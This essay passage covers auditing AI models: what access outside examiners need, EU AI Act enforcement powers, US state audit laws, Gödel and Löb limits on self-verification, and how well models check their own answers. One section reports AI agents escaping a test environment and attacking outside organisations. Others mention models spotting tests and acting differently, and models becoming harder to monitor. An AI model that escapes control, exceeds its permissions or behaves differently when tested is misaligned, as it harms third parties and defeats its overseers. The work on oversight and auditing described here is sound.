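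With white-box access, the examiner can also repeat the patching experiments that located the fault, to check whether the edit removed the faulty step or only stopped it from affecting the answer in the cases tested. If the step is still there, a differently worded question might let it affect the answer again.

Lei and colleagues measured the effect of single edits, but a model in use would probably need many. If every edit preserved 94.3% of the correct answers on other patterns and the losses were independent, ten edits would preserve

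$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$$

or just over half of them. Real losses may overlap or partly cancel out, so this is only an illustration. XCON's maintainers also had to keep changing rules, but they could at least read the ones they hadn't changed. After each new edit to a network, the examiner has to run the tests for the earlier edits again, because the latest one may have undone them.

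## What access do outside examiners have, and who can order a change?

To check an edit properly, an examiner needs the old model, the new one and often the activations of both. If the weights are private, only the developer can provide all of these. The table lists the access each method needs.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing many arguments of one form | Queries and answers | How often the model errs on such arguments |
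| Reading the written reasoning | The full chain of thought | Suspicious steps to test |
| Deleting or changing a written step | Permission to give the model altered reasoning text | Whether the answer depends on the step |
| Probing | Activations, to read | Whether the activations contain a piece of information |
| Patching and ablation | Activations, to read and change during a run | Whether the model uses that information |
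| Proving a minimum accuracy | Weights | A guarantee that covers all inputs |
| Looking for test questions in the training data | Training records | Whether the model may have memorised the answers |
| Editing a rule | A copy of the weights that the examiner may modify | Whether the edit works and what else it changes |
| Confirming that the public gets the repaired model | Evidence from the computers that run it | Which version answers users |

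Weights are the most useful single item for an outside examiner to have. With the weights and the code to run them, an examiner can record and change activations on their own computers. But it is hard to tell from the weights what the model saw in training, and a copy of them doesn't show which version the developer is currently running.

### How much access is enough?

In 2024, most outside audits of leading models still relied on queries alone. That year, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that examiners also need white-box access and information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

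In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues think black-box access is often more than enough for an audit. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and full access to inspecting every part. Their main example is an employer's hiring software that may discriminate by race or sex, which an auditor can test by submitting applications and comparing the results. They add that the training data or the training procedure alone can't show whether the software discriminates, because the same data or the same procedure can produce very different models.

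The two positions suit different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Queries may be enough to find out how often a model gives wrong answers of a certain kind, but they may not show which rule produces those answers, as with the clock and pizza networks. Cen and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, because an auditor with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. But a copy built only from the model's final answers might reach the same answers by a different method.

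Outsiders' access depends heavily on whether the developer has published the weights. Chen and colleagues could patch and ablate Qwen, Llama and Mistral models because anyone can download them. The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers worked for Anthropic, which keeps Claude's weights private.

### Why developers withhold access

Developers worry that an auditor might leak trade secrets to competitors. According to Cen and colleagues, the training procedure is the most likely to reveal them. Anyone who stole the weights could also run the model without paying for its development, and without any safeguards that the developer applies outside the model.

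One remedy is to let examiners work on the developer's premises. Another is to send the examiner's program to the model and return only the results. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes such a system, built on the group's PySyft software.

1. The developer puts the real model and data on a server, along with fake versions in the same format.
2. The examiner downloads the fake versions and uses them to write and try out the audit program.
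3. The developer reads the program and decides whether to allow it.
4. The server runs the program on the real material, and the examiner downloads the answer.

OpenMined's first demonstration deals with records of a system's use, but the same arrangement could work for activation patching. An examiner might submit a program that patches one layer on 500 pairs of arguments and receive 500 changes in probability without seeing the model's weights.

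However, the developer sees every question in advance and can refuse it. Research on a network's internals would also be very slow, because each experiment depends on the result of the last and would need its own approval. The examiner also has to trust that the server holds the right model. OpenMined proposes using a secure enclave, a chip that can prove which software it is running, for audits that combine several organisations' data. An examiner would also need proof that the weights in the enclave match those in the model the public uses.

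### Will the same access keep working?

More access won't help much if the things examiners look at become less informative. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. The report is based on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities.

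The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but describes more than twenty ways in which those methods could get worse. Some pressures are already visible, such as models' growing ability to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Others depend on which designs developers adopt, and the experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in hidden internal states will replace those that reason in text.

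This is a forecast based on expert judgement, so we can't tell from it how fast audits will become harder. The institute recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on. Many don't do this routinely, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

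Under *Article 91* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can start by requesting the documentation developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply.

*Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself when the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

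The detailed rules on access are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Activation patching needs this last kind of access. The Commission may also ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, and it can make the developer switch off logging of what the examiners do. Under OpenMined's system, by contrast, the developer reads the examiner's program before it runs.

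On paper, examiners working for the Commission can get almost everything in the table. The regulation doesn't mention training records or permission to edit a copy of the weights, but its list isn't exhaustive, and the Commission must specify the access it wants in each decision.

A university researcher can't use these powers to obtain Claude's weights, and the Commission needs one of the two grounds in Article 92 to use them. A model might reason that because measles causes a fever and a patient has a fever, the patient has measles. This affirms the consequent and could harm someone, but on its own it probably wouldn't amount to a systemic risk.

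Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with certain duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may also request that the developer reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make that commitment binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

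### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

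The first serious test of the Commission's powers concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

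Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Act contains exemptions for research, but its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

In early November, the Commission sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A request for information can't produce facts the developer doesn't have. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models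 are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not yet issued a corrective order against either. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

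### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them.

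The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, covers companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. An auditor checks whether the company has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follows it and makes the required disclosures. The enacted version, *Public Act 104-0538*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

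The Illinois audit examines the company's procedures. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards, and note that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if nobody knew which inference rules its model applied.

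Under the engrossed text, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those conditions suit reading documents but could make it hard to analyse activations, which involves saving and comparing large amounts of data.

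The auditor can recommend improvements to the developer's policies but can't order them. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California's SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set out how AI auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider auditors' expertise and their independence from the companies they assess. The law doesn't require any developer to hire such an organization. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

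### Voluntary promises by developers

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but belong to outside organisations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could avoid much of the delay of remote inspection by running one experiment after another. What they could learn about a model's rules would depend on whether they may record and change the model's activations.

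On September 29, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor's findings would not be breaking the law.

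### Ordering a repair and making one

If the Commission ordered a developer to stop its model from affirming the consequent about diseases, the developer could add a warning to the prompt, block medical questions, retrain the model or edit its weights. Any of these might reduce the harm enough to satisfy the Commission, but none would guarantee that the model had learned the right rule. Even the best edits by Lei and colleagues left most of the errors uncorrected.

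Withdrawing the model would stop the mistake on the developer's own service without anyone having to understand the rule. It would also remove everything the model did well. If the developer had published the weights, people who had already downloaded them could keep using the faulty version.

An outsider can edit a copy of a published model but may be unable to make the developer adopt the change. Outsiders hardly needed that power to get the bugs in Lean's kernel fixed, because its developers wanted to fix them and knew how.

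If a developer is less willing, or the repair is less certain, someone has to check the result. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective. To show that the measures were ineffective, its examiners would need access to both the original model and the repaired one.

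## Can a system prove that its own rules are sound?

An outside examiner would have much less to do if a system could prove its own rules sound. Twentieth-century logicians worked out how far a formal system can do this, and their results are mostly negative. Their standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a formal system for the whole numbers. PA has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if zero has the property, and the next number after any number that has it also has it, then all numbers have it.

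PA is about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use it to reason about proofs. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation. "Some number codes a proof of A" is then a statement of arithmetic, written $\Box A$. To prove itself sound, a formal system T would have to prove $\Box A \rightarrow A$ for every statement A, meaning that if T proves A, then A is true. Consistency is a weaker claim, which requires only that T doesn't prove the falsehood 0 = 1, written $\neg\Box(0=1)$.

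### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A different system may still prove it consistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 deals with soundness, one statement at a time. Such a system T can prove $\Box A \rightarrow A$ (if A is provable in T, then A holds) only when it already proves A.

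Both theorems assume that a program can recognise T's axioms. They also rely on three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out:

1. If T proves A, then T proves $\Box A$.
2. T proves $\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (\Box A \rightarrow \Box B)$. This is modus ponens applied to provable statements.
3. T proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$, so T can prove condition 1 about itself.

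PA and many weaker systems meet these conditions. To prove Löb's theorem, we assume that T proves $\Box A \rightarrow A$. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence $\psi$ that T proves equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then A".

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow A)$ | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | $\Box(\psi \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow A))$ | Left-to-right half of step 1, condition 1 |
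| 3 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box(\Box\psi \rightarrow A)$ | Step 2, condition 2 |
| 4 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box A)$ | Step 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$ | Condition 3 |
| 6 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box A$ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | $\Box\psi \rightarrow A$ | Step 6 and the assumption |
| 8 | $\psi$ | Step 7, right-to-left half of step 1 |
| 9 | $\Box\psi$ | Step 8, condition 1 |
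| 10 | $A$ | Steps 7 and 9, modus ponens |

If T could prove $\psi$, it could also prove A (step 6). The assumption lets T infer A from "A is provable" (step 7). Step 7 is equivalent to $\psi$, so T proves $\psi$, and A follows.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is false but nobody knows it yet. If our system could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if the system proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

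Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. A system that proves its own consistency proves $\neg\Box(0=1)$, so it also proves $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

Changing the definition of "provable" avoids this result too easily. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) gives the example of a definition that counts a statement as "provable" if it has a proof and isn't 0 = 1. Any system with a little arithmetic can show that 0 = 1 isn't "provable" in this sense, but so can an inconsistent system. The new definition doesn't meet the conditions that Löb's proof needs.

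### What would a system's own certificate be worth?

If someone found a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that PA is consistent, it would show that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

The certificate would be weak evidence even if Gödel's theorem were false. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If a system proves both that the shop is open and that it isn't, it can infer "the shop is open or this system is consistent" from the first claim, then use the second to conclude that the system is consistent. An inconsistent system can therefore prove its own consistency, so such a proof doesn't establish that a system is consistent.

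An examiner also needs more than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. If PA is consistent, then so is the system formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent", because PA can't refute that axiom. The added axiom is false, but an examiner who tested the new system only for contradictions would never find the fault.

### Help from another system

In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by adding a principle about ordinals that PA lacks. Ordinals extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is $\omega$. Later ones include $\omega^\omega$ and $\omega^{\omega^\omega}$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the first ordinal beyond all such towers. The added principle is that a sequence of ordinals below $\varepsilon_0$ can't decrease forever. Gentzen assigned one of these ordinals to each proof in PA and showed how to turn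 any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would give a sequence that decreases forever, so PA can't prove a contradiction.

PA can prove the induction principle behind this argument up to any particular ordinal below $\varepsilon_0$, but not up to $\varepsilon_0$ itself. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), such consistency proofs require new axioms, which bring incompleteness of their own. The proof can reassure someone who doubts PA only if they find the extra principle more convincing than the consistency of PA. We could also add "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom. The larger system then proves PA consistent but can't prove its own consistency, and adding another axiom to fix this produces a system with the same limitation.

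For each finite set of its axioms, however, PA can prove that the set is consistent. PA has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many. Grobner sketches the argument for consistency. PA can't define truth for all its own statements, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed level of complexity. It can then prove that the axioms in the finite set are true, that the inference rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 isn't true.

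The sketch omits a step, because the level of complexity in it varies from proof to proof. A single statement about all proofs from the chosen axioms needs one level that covers them all, but even a proof from simple axioms can use very complicated formulas. The usual remedy is cut elimination, a procedure that rewrites proofs to avoid such formulas.

These results don't amount to a proof within PA that PA is consistent. We can see from outside that PA proves each of its finite parts consistent, but PA can't prove the single statement that every finite part is consistent. Any proof of a contradiction would use only one finite part, so that statement implies that PA is consistent.

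### Artemov's proof of consistency

Sergei Artemov thinks that PA can prove its own consistency if we state consistency differently. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, treats it as an infinite series of statements, one for each possible proof, each claiming that this proof contains no contradiction. His argument uses a selector, a calculation $s$ that takes any number $x$ and produces a PA proof that $x$ doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. PA also proves that the selector always works:

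$$\text{PA} \vdash \forall x\,[\,s(x) \text{ codes a proof of ``}x\text{ does not code a proof of } 0=1\text{''}\,]$$

Given a supposed proof, the selector measures the complexity of the proof's formulas, selects a definition of truth that covers them, and shows line by line that each one is true.

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that Gödel's consistency formula is too strong. PA has unintended models with extra, "non-standard" numbers, and the formula's "for all $x$" covers these too. In some of these models, a non-standard number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it doesn't correspond to any finite proof.

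The formal result is weaker evidence than it appears, because another selector can satisfy the same formula by a trick. In an example Grobner describes, if $x$ doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If $x$ does code such a proof, the selector uses the contradiction to prove that $x$ doesn't. This works in any system with enough arithmetic, including an inconsistent one.

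Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the selector. The formal version confirms that this argument uses no outside assumptions. He points out that Gödel's approach also depends on an informal judgement, since somebody has to decide that a formula expresses consistency. This is a fair reply, but it means that the informal argument is the part that persuades people. Someone who doubts PA's induction axioms has no reason to accept an argument that uses them.

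A more serious limit comes from Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, which credits the result to earlier work by Ignjatović. A system T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when T can prove

$$\text{Con}(T) \rightarrow \text{Con}(W)$$

where Con means "is consistent". If W is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivial. Gadsby takes no side on whether a selector proof amounts to proving consistency. For an audit, though, the result makes selector proofs much less useful, because the assurance depends on the very thing the examiner wanted to know.

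Artemov concludes that formal systems face no intrinsic logical barrier to verifying their actual derivations, and that this removes a perceived obstacle to self-verifying AI. Peano arithmetic can check any given proof for a contradiction, but so can a short program that checks the proof and looks at its last line. It would be more useful for a system to be able to rely on proofs it hasn't examined.

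### Machines that have to trust a proof

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, uses a problem from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff to show why it matters whether a system can prove its own rules sound. Suppose a machine is allowed to perform an action once it has proved a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons by the same rules, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable ($\Box A$), but it can't conclude A, because it has no general proof that its rules are sound. It has to get the assistant's proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

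Letting the machine act on $\Box A$ as well as on A would not be enough, because it might prove "A, or A is provable" without proving either half, and then it still couldn't act. Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that a statement has a perfect justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. The machine may act on any statement it has proved assertible.

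Weaver gives up two familiar principles to avoid a contradiction. The system can't generally infer A from "A is assertible", and it can't assume that every statement is either assertible or not. So it proves something weaker than its own soundness.

Weaver also proves that if the original system is sound, no false statement of arithmetic becomes assertible. Consistency isn't enough, because if the original system is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything else then becomes assertible, and the machine may perform every action on its list. The method therefore lets a machine with sound rules use its own results more freely, but doesn't show whether the rules are sound.

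Approving a successor that will act independently, or a rewrite of its own code, is even harder for a machine because it must trust all the successor's future conclusions. Weaver offers a solution in which each machine follows a slightly stricter standard than its predecessor, but acknowledges that the construction is nonstandard.

Real machines have limited memory, but limiting proofs to a practical length doesn't in general make it safe for a system to trust its own proofs. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose a system proves, for every $k$, that if $p(k)$ has a proof within a certain length, then $p(k)$ holds. If the length limit grows fast enough with $k$, the system then proves $p(k)$ for all sufficiently large $k$.

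### Weaker arithmetic and weaker knowledge

Dan Willard avoided Gödel's theorem by weakening arithmetic. His *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) describes consistent systems that can prove their own consistency. They use operations such as subtraction and division, which don't produce larger numbers, and they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Without that fact, they can't carry out the reasoning about codes that Gödel's theorem depends on.

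Willard's systems are an exception to the usual result, but they prove their consistency from an axiom that asserts it. The reason to believe that axiom is Willard's proof in ordinary mathematics, outside the systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves facts about multiplication that these systems can't, so the method wouldn't help someone who wants to check PA or anything stronger.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) studies knowledge and belief instead of proof. Common logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. If the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, the ten steps above still work with "the agent knows" in place of the box, and it follows that the agent knows every statement, true or false. Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping the second assumption, which corresponds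 to condition 3.

This blocks Löb's theorem but not an older problem, the paradox of the knower. Let D be the sentence "the agent doesn't know D".

1. If the agent knew D, then D would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know D.
2. That is what D claims, so we have proved D.
3. Ahrenbach's logic still has the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows D. This contradicts step 1.

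The argument doesn't depend on the assumption that Ahrenbach drops, so a logic of knowledge that allows such sentences has to drop something else as well. The problem may be easier to avoid in a logic of belief, because beliefs don't have to be true.

### Proof checkers that verify proof checkers

A proof checker can fail because its written rules are unsound or because its code doesn't follow them. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that the code is correct, so verifying a checker is still useful. Four projects have tried to prove a checker's code correct, each in a different way.

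In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used the checker HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, which has about 400 lines of code. He got around Gödel's theorem by making the system being verified weaker than the one verifying it. In 2022, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a new version of HOL Light that they verified in a related checker, HOL4. The MetaCoq project aims to verify the checker Coq, now called Rocq, from inside Coq. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean, an independent version of Lean's kernel, in Lean itself, partly so that people could prove things about it.

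| Project | What its developers proved | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | The core rules are consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. With a stronger axiom added to the examining system, the full core rules are consistent too. | The examining system is sound, and the model matches the real code. It left out the mechanism for definitions. |
| Candle | Every theorem that the program's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses. | HOL4 is sound, a suitable universe of sets exists, and the description of the processor is accurate. |
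| MetaCoq | A checker for most of Coq's kernel accepts only what Coq's written rules allow. | The written rules have certain properties, including that every calculation in them ends. |
| Lean4lean | By 2024, only the first steps towards showing that the checker follows Lean's written rules. | Lean is sound. |

MetaCoq has to assume that calculations always end. This assumption implies that Coq is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Coq can't prove it unless Coq is inconsistent. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues presented the verified checker in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) and describe the result as a move from trusting code to trusting a theory. This is a gain because they report that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel, while the theory behind it was much more stable.

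A finished proof that Lean's code follows its written rules should have exposed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Lean4lean had the same bug, and writing a checker in a language suited to proofs doesn't help until somebody completes the proof. A proof about the kernel's source code would have missed the overflowing memory counter, which was in the software beneath the kernel. Candle's proof extends to the machine code, where such faults occur.

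A faulty checker could in principle approve a false proof of its own correctness, but people who try to prove a faulty rule correct usually get stuck at the fault and so find it. This is less reassuring if an AI model writes the proof, because the model might exploit a bug in the checker, so a separately written checker should also check the proof.

### What carries over to a language model

A language model isn't a formal system of this kind. It has no fixed list of axioms, and it may accept a statement in one conversation and reject it in the next. It can also contradict itself without asserting every statement. Gödel's and Löb's theorems therefore don't rule out a model correctly judging its own rules, and Artemov's and Willard's results don't show that it can. If the model writes proofs in Lean, the theorems apply to Lean but not to the model's choice of what to prove.

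The point about weak evidence does carry over, since it doesn't depend on arithmetic. Suppose a model that affirms the consequent has to judge its own rules. It might reason that if its rules are sound, its answer about the shop will be right, that the answer was right, and that its rules are therefore sound. This argument itself affirms the consequent, so the model has used its faulty rule to conclude that its rules are sound. A model with sound rules might report the same verdict for better reasons, and an examiner who sees only the verdict can't tell the two models apart.

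A model's confidence in its own answers is also closer to an estimate than to a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes making such estimates with a "heuristic estimator", which always gives a best guess and revises it as new arguments arrive. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict until it receives a proof. Without an argument connecting two events, the estimator treats them as independent.

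In one of their examples, treating "$x$ is prime" and "$x+1$ is prime" as independent leads us to predict with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A model that estimated its own reliability could make a similar mistake by treating several checks as independent when the same faulty rule affects them all. We need experiments, not logic, to find out how often models catch their own errors.

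### Who examines the examiner?

An outside examiner's rules also rest on something unproved. Candle depends on HOL4, and anyone who verified HOL4 would need another system. Even the truth table that justifies modus ponens convinces only someone who can already reason from the four cases to a conclusion. Each added argument would need another, as with Carroll's Tortoise. At some point people have to accept a rule because it seems clearly right and has survived a great deal of use.

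J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued that people have an advantage over machines because we can see that PA is consistent, although PA can't prove it. But people usually reach this conclusion by reasoning that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and that its rules preserve truth. This argument uses principles that go beyond PA, and a program that has those principles can give the same argument. Neither the person nor the program has proved the principles.

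An examiner can be useful without a proof of its own soundness, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it examines. HOL4 might contain an error, but the error would hide a fault in Candle only if it affected the proof about Candle in just the right way, which is much less likely than a faulty system passing its own check. A language model that judges another model trained on much of the same text offers less protection, because both may have learned the same bad rule.

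## How well do models catch their own errors?

A model's approval of its own answer is good evidence only if the model would probably have rejected a wrong one. Suppose a language model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A verifier, which may be the same model in a new conversation, then accepts or rejects each answer. It accepts 63 of the 70 right answers. How strongly its approval indicates that an answer is right depends on how many of the 30 wrong answers it also accepts.

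| Share of wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| 70% | 63 | 21 | 75% |
| 20% | 63 | 6 | 91% |

If the verifier accepts 27 of the 30 wrong answers, its approval adds nothing, because 70% of the accepted answers are right, the same share as before checking. If it accepted all 30, only 68% would be right, and the user would do better without it. A model can easily accept this many wrong answers when it checks its own work. If it affirms the consequent when it answers, it may well do so again when it checks, and will then accept answers it ought to reject. A check therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the solver's.

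### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, turn this into a measure called verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)f} - a$$

Here $a$ is the share of the solver's answers that are right, $t$ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The gains in the table are 0, 5 and 21 percentage points. The verifier's accuracy would be a poor substitute for the gain, because if a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is also 95% accurate but has a gain of zero.

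Researchers at New York University tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on nine benchmarks. Each verifier received a question and a solver's answer, reasoned in writing, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. Models checked their own answers, those of models from the same family (such as a larger Llama checking a smaller one), and those of models from other families.

Checking across families generally produced the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues also found that the more a solver's written solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more of the solver's wrong answers the verifier accepted.

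The two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suspect that these reasoning models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

If that is right, the errors left in a finished answer are mostly ones the model can't recognise. Suppose a model would make 30 errors in 100 answers and can recognise 20 of them. If it corrects those 20 as it works, checking again by the same method will find few of the other 10. The second check would then gain little because the model had already used its ability to check, not because it lacked that ability.

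However, a model may write "wait" without checking anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses which found that most of these apparent checks are "fake verification" and barely affect the answer. If so, the models' preference for solutions like their own may explain more of the result than earlier checking does. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict that a model will accept most of the errors in its finished answers.

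Verifier gain can overstate the improvement in accuracy when the solver retries until the verifier accepts an answer, which is the use Lu and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a solver gets half the questions right 99% of the time and the other half right 1% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 32 points. But if the solver retries every rejected answer, its final accuracy is only about 52%, because on the hard questions the verifier will nearly always accept a wrong answer before the solver produces a right one. An examiner who discards rejected answers instead of retrying them gets 82% accuracy on the accepted ones, but few answers to the hard questions. In experiments with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, verifier gain still predicted fairly well which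 pairs would benefit most.

### Why some answers are easier to check

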